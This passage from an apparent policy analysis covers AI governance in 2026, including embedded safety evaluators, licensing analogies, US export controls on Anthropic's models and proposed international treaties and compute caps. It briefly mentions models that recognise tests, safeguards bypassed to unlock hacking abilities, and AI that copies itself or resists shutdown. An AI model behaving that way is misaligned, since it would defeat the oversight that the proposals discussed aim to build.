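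In a companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. An evaluator that only wanted to please Anthropic would probably have left out the second point.

But nobody else can check the reasoning. A UK House of Commons committee wrote to Anthropic about the redactions on November 27, and Pip White, the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused to supply the missing material. White (2026) called it "highly commercially sensitive" and accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners regulators station inside large banks, but those examiners work for the government, which sees their full findings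 and can act on them.

OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. Sam Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September, and on November 16 the company announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. Goodfire will study model internals, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026) likens this to contract work in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo and Transluce have published the most detailed terms, Apollo in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

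| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks |
| What the company can keep out of the report | Narrow categories fixed in advance | Confidential information, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information; all results on internal-only models |
| What the evaluator can disclose about this | Whether it thinks a redaction was justified | How redactions affect its conclusions | Whether restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions |

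Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI has approved a list of employees in advance, and Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches it. An employee with a serious worry would probably hesitate to come forward. One critic told NPR that none of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

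OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that in September the company had already listed time to fix problems before publication among its principles. A short delay is sensible when a report describes a weakness that attackers could use. But with no outside limit, a delay could last until customers had adopted the model.

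One useful protection for Transluce is that its unredacted findings, including those on internal models that it can't publish, will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, although OpenAI covers the computing costs, approves the staff and decides on requests for further access. Anthropic, by contrast, will pay the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, while acknowledging that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Accenture also earns money by helping businesses deploy AI.

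All of this work is voluntary. Gyges (2026) objected in September, in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, that METR had no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke, and that METR's staff had close social ties to the companies. Anthropic later promised not to veto reports, which partly addresses the first objection, and expelling METR would now be embarrassing. But no law would stop Anthropic from expelling METR, and OpenAI can end its experiment by not renewing it.

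### Licensing without proof

Regulators in other fields also issue licences without proof of safety. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepts a given fault in an airliner if it would cause a catastrophic failure no more than about once in a billion flight hours. A thousand aircraft flying without a break would take about 114 years to log a billion hours, so no flight test could confirm that figure. Instead, the FAA examines the design, has the parts tested and reviews calculations of how faults could combine. Nobody can calculate a failure rate for complex software this way, so the FAA checks that the developers followed a strict process for writing and testing it. After approval, airlines report faults and the FAA can ground the fleet.

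AI licensing need not wait for a perfect test, because inspectors can check a developer's procedures without having to predict what its models will do. They could have found out whether the test environments behind the 2026 break-ins were really cut off from the internet. They can also check who has access to the weights, whether monitoring covers internal use and what happens to employees who raise concerns.

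The answer is weaker for a model's own tendencies, because aviation's rules draw on decades of crash investigations, and no comparable record shows which training methods reliably produce a well-behaved model. Certifying a process also works only if the regulator examines it closely. The FAA delegated much of the approval of the 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees and failed to appreciate the danger of a flight-control system that later contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people.

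Monitoring can help with models that recognise tests. From 2009 to 2015, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that detected official emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. Researchers found the discrepancy by measuring cars' emissions on the road. Regulators could likewise require developers to monitor how models behave in ordinary use, including inside the company, and to give inspectors the records.

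But monitoring finds many problems only after they have begun to do harm. After the first 737 MAX crash, in October 2018, FAA analysts estimated that the aircraft could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix. The agency warned pilots but let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. The second crash came less than five months after the first. Aviation can learn from crashes, terrible as they are, because even the worst one kills a limited number of people. An AI regulator could limit the harm from early failures by licensing a model for a small group of vetted customers first and widening access as its record grew. This would not protect against a model that became dangerous before it left the company, so the regulator would still depend on evaluators with inside access.

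## Would licensing shield big companies or hand governments too much power?

A regulator that can block the release of AI models would attract attempts to influence it. Large companies might use it to keep out smaller rivals, and a president might use it to reward friends and punish critics. Other opponents of licensing worry more that the regulator would cause delays, restrict speech and never be able to control some models.

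### Would the largest companies capture the regulator?

Tom Wheeler chaired the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses the use of radio frequencies in the United States, from 2013 to 2017. He argued in Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024) that a licence is first of all a way to exclude people. Broadcasting licences were supposed to prevent interference and encourage competition and diverse voices, but industry pressure weakened the requirements on competition and diversity. Licence holders grew rich and used their political influence to protect themselves. Wheeler expected a licence to be the same kind of "golden ticket" for the leading AI developers.

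David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, has a similar worry. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he kept a licensing regime out of Trump's June executive order on AI because he feared "regulatory capture" by the biggest companies. According to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026), he used the same phrase about Dario Amodei's plan to let the government block models.

The history of American aviation offers some support for the concern that licensing shields big companies. Until 1978 an airline needed permission from the Civil Aeronautics Board to fly between states. The board considered whether the public needed another service, and existing airlines could object. Between 1950 and 1974 it received 79 applications from companies seeking to enter the scheduled airline business and granted none, according to Stephen Breyer's *Regulation and Its Reform* (1982). Congress then abolished these controls,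 and new airlines entered the market.

But those new airlines still needed a safety certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration. This didn't keep them out, because any company that met the standard could get one. The board had been deciding whether there was room for a competitor, which an AI regulator has no reason to do. Radio licences are scarce because two stations on the same frequency interfere with each other, but AI licences have no similar limit.

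The cost of a safety licence can exclude smaller companies. If compliance cost $20 million a year, that would be 4 per cent of revenue for a company earning $500 million and 0.04 per cent for one earning $50 billion. The usual reply is to license only the largest spenders, just as the FRONTIER Act limits its continuing assessments to them. For a company at that bill's top revenue threshold of $5 billion, the same cost would be 0.4 per cent of revenue.

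This largely answers the complaint about start-ups. It does less to stop the regulator from siding with the companies it oversees, and may even make that more likely. An agency that deals with five companies, hires from them and learns the technology from them will tend to see problems as they do, and there will be no smaller licence holders to disagree.

Wheeler would prefer an expert agency that sets standards for the effects of all AI products, whatever their size. His example is Tickle Me Elmo, a talking toy that had to meet the FCC's technical standards because it emitted a weak radio signal, although the FCC had no say in how the toy worked. Manufacturers generally need some form of FCC authorisation before they can sell such devices, so this approach still involves a kind of licence, though one that any number of companies can get.

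### Did licensing stop nuclear power?

Opponents of licensing often point to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which opened in 1975. The first reactors to go from application to operation under the NRC were two at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, which started up in 2023 and 2024. If an AI agency had the same effect, it would delay medical and scientific progress by decades.

The timing doesn't fit this story very well. American utilities cancelled more than 100 reactors, including every one they had ordered after 1973. Demand for electricity had been growing at about 7 per cent a year, but growth fell to roughly 3 per cent after the 1973 oil crisis, so utilities had ordered far more power stations than they needed. High interest rates also made slow construction projects much more expensive.

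Regulation did add to the cost. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the NRC required changes to plants that were already under construction. In *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (2020), Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues found that more than half of the rise in costs between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" factors outside the reactor hardware, such as engineering services and supervision. The cost of the containment building more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explained only part of the increase. Some of the extra engineering and supervision was probably a response to regulation, but the study makes it unlikely that the rise in costs had a single cause.

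Later events are more telling. From 2012 the NRC licensed 14 new reactors. Utilities started building four and finished two, both at Vogtle. The owners of the other two, in South Carolina, gave up in 2017 after spending about $9 billion. For most of these projects, getting a licence was clearly not the main obstacle.

Delay would matter more in AI, though. A reactor can run for 60 years, so a three-year review equals 5 per cent of its working life. A three-month review would take up a quarter of the life of a model that its developer expects to replace within a year. An AI agency would therefore need short deadlines and enough staff to meet them. Congress could also require the agency to consider the benefits of new models. In 2024 it gave the NRC a similar instruction, to license reactors without unnecessarily limiting their benefits to society.

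Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, wants an independent AI agency similar to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The nuclear model is attractive partly because it emphasises containing accidents. Mark and Scher (2025) note in *Governing AI R&D* that a nuclear developer must qualify for both a construction permit and an operating licence, and must include accident-prevention features in the plant. As AI equivalents, they suggest cutting systems off from outside networks and preventing models from escaping.

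Another attraction is independence. The NRC has five commissioners with staggered five-year terms, and no more than three can belong to the same party. These rules should make it harder for a president to trade approvals for favours. But in June 2025 Trump fired commissioner Christopher Hanson, who said he had been given no cause. Fixed terms may therefore protect an AI agency less than their supporters hope.

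### The American interventions of 2026

The United States has already tried government control over AI releases, without a licensing law. Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI on June 2, 2026, after shelving a draft in May. Before he shelved it, some officials had compared the planned oversight to an "FDA for AI", according to Tech Policy Press.

The order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), was mainly about hacking. It told agencies to develop a classified test of models' cyber abilities, and it let the director of the National Security Agency decide which models were powerful enough to count as "covered". Developers could volunteer to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, whom they would choose with the government.

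The order added that nothing in the section authorised a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". That clause limited only what officials could do under that section. Agencies kept their existing powers under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of them ten days later.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9. It gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of security partners. On Friday, June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic it would need a licence to export either model. American export law also treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States as an export. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone that night.

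An administration official told Axios that another company claimed to have bypassed the model's safeguards and that Anthropic had refused to pause the release. The official said the model had to stay locked down until the government strengthened its own defences. In a Politico interview quoted by IAPP, another official called the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours". Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* also reports concern that China might be able to use or copy Mythos.

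Anthropic's account is very different. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter contained no details of the security concern. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a source close to the company says officials had first called to demand that Anthropic take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes.

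The method came from researchers at Amazon, who had prompted Fable 5 to find several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that every other model the company tested could produce the same demonstration, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. But Fox Business reported that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked Fable 5's full hacking abilities. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but it named the models it had tested, and others could repeat the comparison.

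On June 26 the government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. On June 30 it lifted the controls on both models, writing in a letter that a licence was "no longer required", according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Customers got Fable 5 back the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time, though it also blocked more coding requests that were harmless. The company promised government testers earlier access and a share of its computing power. Lutnick wrote that the two weeks of work had ensured Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026), but this explanation left unclear what the next company would have to do.

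Before OpenAI launched GPT-5.6, the White House's cyber and science offices asked it to limit the model to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. Axios' source said that the model had "Mythos-like" abilities and that officials wanted to be sure of its safeguards. The administration also hoped to give intelligence agencies time to identify threats before hostile governments got access, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*.

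OpenAI began the limited preview on June 26 but objected publicly that such a process should not become the "long-term default", because it kept good tools from users, cyber defenders and others (quoted in Constellation Research's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 in limited preview pending US goverment sign off*). After more testing by CAISI, OpenAI released the model to everyone on July 9. Fortune (2026) reported that Sam Altman described a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

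The administration finished the voluntary framework on August 3 and discussed it with a handful of large companies the next day, but decided not to publish it. The framework is not classified, but its threshold for coverage is, according to The Next Web. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the public still could not see the framework.

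Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, points out that only big companies have read the rules. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) describes a worry that other firms might not volunteer because they know too little about the process. This is better evidence of favouritism towards large companies than anything in Amodei's plan, and it arose under a scheme that officially required no licence.

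### Was this licensing in all but name?

A White House official denied that the government had cleared GPT-5.6. "No such permission is required or granted," the official told Axios in another *Scoop* (2026), adding that companies alone decided when to release their models. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, replies that no single step created a licensing system, but the steps together amounted to one because every developer had seen what happened to Anthropic.

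The government imposed a literal licence requirement on Anthropic, though for exports. OpenAI's case is less clear. No law required it to wait, but its closest rival had just lost its two newest products overnight, so treating the government's request as optional would have been reckless.

The Center for American Progress accepts that the controls on Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same, but it objects to the discretion they gave the president. He could secretly make the Republican National Committee a "trusted partner" with early access to a new model before an election, and leave out the Democrats. He could hold back one company's model while approving a competitor's in which his family had invested, or demand that a model express certain political views.

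These examples are hypothetical, but the administration had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February, when the Defense Department moved to label the company a "supply chain risk", so it is reasonable to suspect retaliation. Retaliation is less likely to be the whole explanation, though, because two weeks later officials restricted a model with similar abilities from OpenAI, a company they were on good terms with.

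The think tank wants Congress to give the president a clear but temporary power to restrict models. The government would have to disclose its use of the power, companies could challenge it in court, and Congress might be able to override it. These protections would apply whichever law the president relied on. That last condition is essential because an administration could otherwise avoid the new procedure by going back to export controls, and the 2018 law behind those controls exempts most decisions from the usual form of judicial review.

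Time limits would have made little difference in 2026. Anthropic's models were unavailable to most customers for less than three weeks and OpenAI's preview lasted 13 days, both shorter than the 45 days the FRONTIER Act allows for a provisional order. The bill's requirement to state the conditions for lifting an order would have helped more. Anthropic supports giving the government the power to block unsafe releases, but through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

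A law of this kind would also make the power permanent and more respectable, so a later president might use it more often than an improvised one. I think the 2026 cases weaken this objection, because the improvised power proved easy to use.

### Does a licence restrict speech?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution makes it hard for the government to require permission before someone speaks or publishes. Courts have not settled whether an AI model counts as speech. The closest precedent is a 1990s case about export licences. The government treated encryption software as a weapon, so Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, needed a licence to publish a program he had written, and he sued. Federal judges agreed that his source code, which people can read, was a form of expression. The ruling never became binding, because the appeals court withdrew it for a rehearing and the government then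 relaxed its rules.

Mark and Scher infer that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to train a model, which engineers write and discuss, but not the model's weights. The weights are billions of numbers that function as instructions to a machine, and nobody reads them to learn what the developer thinks. The text a model produces is harder to classify, but courts would probably protect much of it as the user's speech, because people use models to express themselves and readers have a right to receive information.

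Even if a court treated releasing a model as speech, it could still uphold a licensing requirement. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down Maryland's system for licensing films because it lacked procedural safeguards. From this and later cases, Mark and Scher derive four requirements: clear standards, prompt decisions, access to the courts, and a burden on the government to justify a refusal. If the August framework were compulsory, it would do badly on the first requirement because it is unpublished, so companies can't know whether they meet its standards.

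Whether a safety test survives in court also depends on its content. A rule that restricts speech because of its subject must usually be narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest, and few such rules meet that standard. A test of whether a model will give instructions for a biological weapon might count as such a rule. Mark and Scher still expect it to survive, because in 2010 the Supreme Court let the government ban even training in peaceful conflict resolution for designated terrorist groups, without proof that an attack was imminent. They are less sure about tests for loss of control, which some judges may find too speculative. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants much stricter limits on AI, so he may be more hopeful about the courts than an opponent would be. But he and Mark also identify a serious obstacle in administrative law, since an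 agency would need clear authority from Congress and ordinary rulemaking may be too slow for AI.

The constitutional problem remains even if review is voluntary. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that officials may not coerce private companies in order to punish or suppress views they dislike. If an administration used the threat of export controls to change a model's political answers, the developer would have a strong case, but it would have to be willing to sue the government that reviews its products.

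Restricting research papers would be much harder to defend than licensing models. Under the test from the 1971 Pentagon Papers case, the government would have to show that publication would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. In 1979 it persuaded a judge to block a magazine article about the hydrogen bomb, but it dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information.

### Models that anyone can download

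The same thing can happen to a model. A licensing body can stop an American company from publishing dangerous weights, but it can't recall them once they are published. Wheeler compares unlicensed AI to pirate radio, which the FCC tracks down with direction-finding vehicles. The comparison is too optimistic in one respect, since an illegal station has to broadcast a signal and a model on a private computer does not. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, makes a related point about the June controls, arguing that export controls work by tracking physical goods through chokepoints, which software doesn't have.

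However, the software needs physical hardware to run. At one byte for each parameter, DeepSeek-V3's weights take up 671 gigabytes, and an H100 chip holds 80, so the model needs at least nine chips to run at full speed. Most users would rent the chips. A national law could require cloud companies to refuse to host unlicensed models and forbid businesses to build products on them. The law would not stop someone who compressed the model to fit on fewer chips or rented chips abroad.

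Foreign developers pose a similar problem. The United States can keep a Chinese model out of American products but can't stop its developer from training it or publishing it elsewhere. Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was one of the models that matched Fable 5's demonstration in Anthropic's tests. If those tests were right, the export controls kept a model from customers for more than two weeks, while attackers could still get the ability that had alarmed the government.

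The August framework widens this gap. It excludes open models, according to sources cited in a third Axios report, *Scoop* (2026). The government therefore reviews models that their developers could still switch off, but not those that nobody could recall. If the review became compulsory in this form, a developer could avoid it by publishing its weights, when a safety rule should encourage the opposite.

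A national licence can still delay the spread of a dangerous new ability. If the best unlicensed models were six months behind the best licensed ones, holding back a licensed model with such an ability would give defenders up to six months to repair their software. That was roughly the administration's argument for locking down Mythos until its own systems were ready. The benefit shrinks as the gap closes, and if no one can defend against the ability, a national licence can only delay its spread.

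### What better drafting could fix

Favouritism, secrecy and slow reviews are mostly faults of particular licensing designs. A law can require a published standard, a licence for everyone who meets it, a deadline for decisions and court review of refusals. The constitutional cases support the same approach, because the safeguards that protect speech also help against a vindictive president. Regulators would still have some discretion, because the science of testing is too weak for a rule that decides every case mechanically. The events of 2026 gave people reason to fear both bad regulators and bad models, and how much this discretion matters depends on which they fear more.

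One country's licensing law cannot solve the problem of foreign models, however it is written. The stricter the law, the more that country's developers lose to competitors elsewhere, and the more the law's safety benefits depend on what other governments allow.

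## What would a global AI treaty require?

Only governments can join a treaty, so an AI treaty would bind OpenAI or DeepSeek only once their governments made it national law.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) gives two American examples of national laws that carry out treaties. After the United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention, Congress passed a law in 1998 to make American companies comply. Congress also amended the Clean Air Act to carry out the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. If a legislature never passes such a law, its country breaks the treaty, but its companies can generally continue legally.

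An AI treaty would therefore need something like the licensing laws already described in every country with a serious developer. In the United States, it would also need the support of two-thirds of the Senate. Proposals differ mainly in what governments would have to promise: to forbid particular uses of AI, to regulate developers to a common standard, or, in the strictest proposals, to stop large training runs.

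### The Council of Europe convention

One binding treaty on AI already exists, although it is not yet in force. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the European Union, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature on September 5, 2024. The Council of Europe (2026) describes the treaty's aim as making the use of AI "fully consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law".

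Governments that join the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI must identify and reduce the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must also give people a way to complain when an AI system has violated their rights, and set up some form of oversight. Each government has to consider whether any uses of AI need a moratorium or a ban, but it can decide that none do. The main check on compliance is a report that each party must make to a conference of the parties within two years of joining.

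The exemptions matter more for frontier developers. The convention doesn't cover national defence, and governments don't have to apply it to work that protects their national security. It also mostly exempts research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Most of what a frontier developer does before release would therefore fall outside it.

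The *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* applies in full to public authorities and to companies working on their behalf. For all other companies, each government can either apply the convention's duties or take "other appropriate measures". According to the Dutch government's Treaty Database, Norway chose to apply the duties and Ukraine chose other measures. The European Union will apply the convention to companies through its AI Act, which they already have to obey, so joining will change little for them.

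By late October 2026, the Council of Europe's AI convention had 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain, Japan and the EU, but not China. Signing signals an intention to join, and a government takes on the main duties only when it ratifies. Only the EU had ratified, on May 15, 2026. The convention needs five ratifications to take effect, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member state, so the remaining four must include at least three that are. Even if the fifth ratification came in December 2026, the convention would not take effect until April 1, 2027.

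### Red lines

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society launched at the United Nations in September 2025, urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on uses and behaviours of AI that they would never permit. More than 300 prominent people have signed it, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. With less than four weeks left, governments had reached no such agreement.

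The call's organisers give examples of possible red lines without endorsing any in particular, because they want scientists and diplomats to work out the definitions. Some examples concern how people use AI, such as giving it the authority to launch nuclear weapons, letting it kill people without meaningful human control, or using it for mass surveillance. Others concern the systems themselves, and would bar developers from building an AI that copies or significantly improves itself without human authorisation, or one that people can't shut down immediately if they lose control of it.

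Bans on uses have the better precedents. As Scher and colleagues note, an existing protocol bans laser weapons specifically designed to blind people permanently. Governments could agree to it partly because it covers a narrow class of weapons that few armies badly wanted. In 2024, the leaders of the United States and China agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, which neither country wanted to hand over to a machine. Agreements have less effect when governments want what they are banning. All 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, adopted a recommendation in 2021 against using AI for mass surveillance. The recommendation is not binding, and governments have continued to use AI for surveillance.

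Compliance with bans on behaviours is hard to verify, because clean test runs can't prove that a model would never copy itself. The wording would also cause disputes. One of the call's examples is the uncontrolled release of AI that finds and exploits software flaws at a rate that "systematically outpaces defensive patching cycles". GPT-6 Astra did original security research in the UK government's tests, but lawyers could argue for years about whether that research meets the definition and whether OpenAI's safeguards make the model's release "controlled".

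The organisers expect three levels of enforcement. A treaty would set the prohibitions, national regulators would license and audit developers, and an international body would check that countries complied. Even a short list of red lines would therefore need most of the same institutions as a licensing scheme.

### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify whether a country's laws and regulator meet an agreed minimum standard. For example, it would assess the American government's oversight of OpenAI, but the American regulator would normally inspect the company itself. Countries with leading developers could therefore keep those developers' secrets from foreign inspectors. A country that lacked its own experts could ask the organisation to monitor companies for it.

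A country that failed to get a certificate would lose trade. Certified countries would refuse to import goods whose supply chains used AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries specialised chips.

Under the plan, a country might have to write these trade bans into its own law to be certified. Each government usually hopes that others will bear the cost of punishing an offender. This requirement would discourage that, because a government that kept trading with the offender would risk losing its own certificate. Enforcement would be the default, and governments would have to act together to avoid it.

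A global AI treaty could be enforced in the way aviation safety standards are. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, sets the standards, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rates other countries' regulators against them. When the FAA downgraded Mexico in May 2021, Mexican airlines could not add new routes to the United States, however safe they were individually. Mexico changed its aviation law and regained its rating in September 2023.

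But an official can see which country an aircraft comes from, whereas AI is much harder to trace. If engineers used an uncertified chatbot to write some of a car's software, a customs officer would have almost no way to tell. The import ban would be easier to apply to AI services themselves, and an export ban on chips would be even easier to enforce.

Large economies would be harder to pressure. Mexico gave in because its airlines needed the American market, but few countries could afford to ban American goods if the United States lost its certificate, and the United States has more frontier developers than any other country. Governments would also have to agree on the minimum standard, so the first version might require little more than the leading countries already do.

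The scheme leaves out military AI. Trager and colleagues argue that private companies do most frontier development, that the serious risks will probably appear there first, and that military arms control would take longer. This is a reasonable place to start, but a government could escape the rules by moving a project into its defence ministry.

### What the nuclear agency does

Most people who want an international AI regulator compare it to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Governments founded the IAEA in 1957 to promote peaceful nuclear energy and ensure that the agency's help did not serve military purposes.

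Much of the work of International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspectors is a kind of accounting. A country declares how much uranium and plutonium it has and where. Inspectors measure the material, compare it with the records, and leave cameras and seals so they can tell if anyone moves it. The agency aims to notice quickly if about 8 kilograms of plutonium, roughly enough for a bomb, goes missing. Scher and colleagues quote IAEA figures of more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals around the world.

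The International Atomic Energy Agency leaves reactor licensing to national regulators, and its safety standards are mostly advisory. It also can't stop a country from building a bomb. If inspectors find a serious breach, the agency's board reports it to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a response.

Those five countries (the United States, Russia, China, France and Britain) also have a special position under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970. They may keep their nuclear weapons and choose where to let inspectors in. The other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and must accept inspections of all their nuclear material. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, while North Korea joined but later left and built a bomb.

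### An IAEA and an NPT for AI

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes AI versions of the International Atomic Energy Agency and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Frontier development would continue under supervision. An International AI Agency would develop safety standards, monitor whether companies and data centres met them, and help other countries share in the benefits of AI. It might eventually send its own inspectors into data centres, unlike the organisation that Trager and colleagues propose.

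A Secure Chips Agreement would be the counterpart to the NPT. Its members would sell large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to countries that met the agency's standards. Governments would have a strong reason to join, because chips go out of date within a few years and a country that lost its supply would soon fall behind. The rules would affect very little ordinary trade, since these chips make up less than one in 400,000 of all chips.

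Belfield argues that chips may be easier to control than nuclear equipment. Each type of equipment on the international list of sensitive nuclear goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Many steps in making an AI chip are done by only one to three companies, in a handful of countries allied to the United States.

Critics object that uranium is a physical material while AI is software. Belfield replies that this is true of a finished model but not of the process that creates it. By 2030 the largest training run might use five gigawatts of power, as much as a city of a million people, which would be hard to hide. The reply works for the largest runs, but Belfield acknowledges that the case would be weaker if better algorithms reduced the need for computing power. DeepSeek-V3, which appeared three months after he finished the paper, performed better than the older GPT-4 with about a sixth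 of the compute he gives for that model.

Several other differences between AI and nuclear material are harder to get around. Stolen plutonium leaves a gap in the inventory, but a thief can copy a model's weights without removing the original, and an inspector who counted the chips afterwards would find nothing missing. Nuclear inspectors can also measure how enriched uranium is. Fuel for most power reactors contains less than 5 per cent of the type of uranium that sustains a chain reaction, while a bomb typically needs about 90 per cent. There is no equivalent measurement for a model, and the same ability to find software flaws can help a company's security team or a criminal.

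The biggest problem is which countries the agency would inspect. The IAEA spends most of its effort on countries that don't have nuclear weapons, while an AI agency would be useful mainly if it could inspect the United States and China. A treaty copied from the NPT would restrict everyone else but let these two keep their most dangerous systems. Belfield thinks an agency of American allies, without China, is more likely at first. It would not cover China's frontier developers, the second-largest group.

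The nuclear system also took a long time to build. The IAEA's first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and its model agreement for full inspections came more than a decade after its founding. Belfield thinks the institutions he proposes could take years or decades. If frontier AI advances as quickly as it did in 2026, an agency on that timetable would write its first standards for models that developers had long since replaced.

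### A ban on large training runs

Scher and his co-authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit whose leaders believe that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. If they are right, supervising frontier developers isn't enough, because no regulator knows how to make such a system safe. The proposed agreement would therefore halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades.

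The treaty would rely mainly on two thresholds for training compute. Governments would ban any training run above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the EU's AI Act and a hundredth of the one in the American state laws. DeepSeek-V3's training run used about three times the proposed limit. Between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer would have to hand over its code and data for review, use only techniques on an approved list, and get written permission before starting. Smaller runs would need no permission.

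Developers would not have to delete existing models, and people could go on using them. But because a developer can improve an old model by training it further, the agreement would limit such training to 10^23 operations. For a model like DeepSeek-V3, with 37 billion parameters active for each token, the standard formula gives

10^23 / (6 × 3.7 × 10^10) ≈ 4.5 × 10^11

tokens, about 3 per cent of its original training data. This is not especially strict, since the techniques that Davidson and colleagues reviewed would typically fit within it. The list of approved techniques would have to prevent most of these improvements.

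The chip rules are meant to make the thresholds enforceable. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to go into a facility that the government had declared and inspectors could monitor. The owners could keep their chips and use them remotely. Sixteen H100s running efficiently would reach 10^22 operations in about a week but need two years to reach 10^24, so someone with a smaller, unmonitored group could not easily train a banned model.

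Governments would have 120 days to find and move all these chips. This looks too short, since the proposal's own more detailed plan allows up to two years to find the smallest clusters.

Limits on research are the most controversial part. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, as Scher and colleagues assume, a model that needs 10^26 operations today would fit under the 10^24 limit in about 4.2 years, by early 2031. To prevent this, governments would ban or monitor research that makes general-purpose models much more capable or reduces the compute needed to train them. They would do the same for research on better AI chips and on ways to spread training across many small sites. Work on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, could continue.

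The ban would extend to teaching and publishing the forbidden research. In the United States, these restrictions would face the same First Amendment objections as any other restriction on research papers, and the Supreme Court has held that a treaty can't override constitutional rights. The closest American precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes certain nuclear information secret from the moment someone creates it, even if that person works outside government. The courts have never settled whether that is constitutional.

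### The 2023 compute cap

Andrea Miotti, who later led the campaign group ControlAI, proposed the same upper limit two years earlier in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023). He called this limit of 10^24 operations the Moratorium Threshold. He also proposed a Danger Threshold of 10^21, above which developers would have to show that they were following safeguards such as risk assessments and outside audits.

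| | Miotti | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| New training banned above | 10^24 operations | 10^24 operations |
| Further training of existing models banned above | No separate limit | 10^23 operations |
| Oversight of training begins at | 10^21 operations, by national regulators | 10^22 operations, with international approval |
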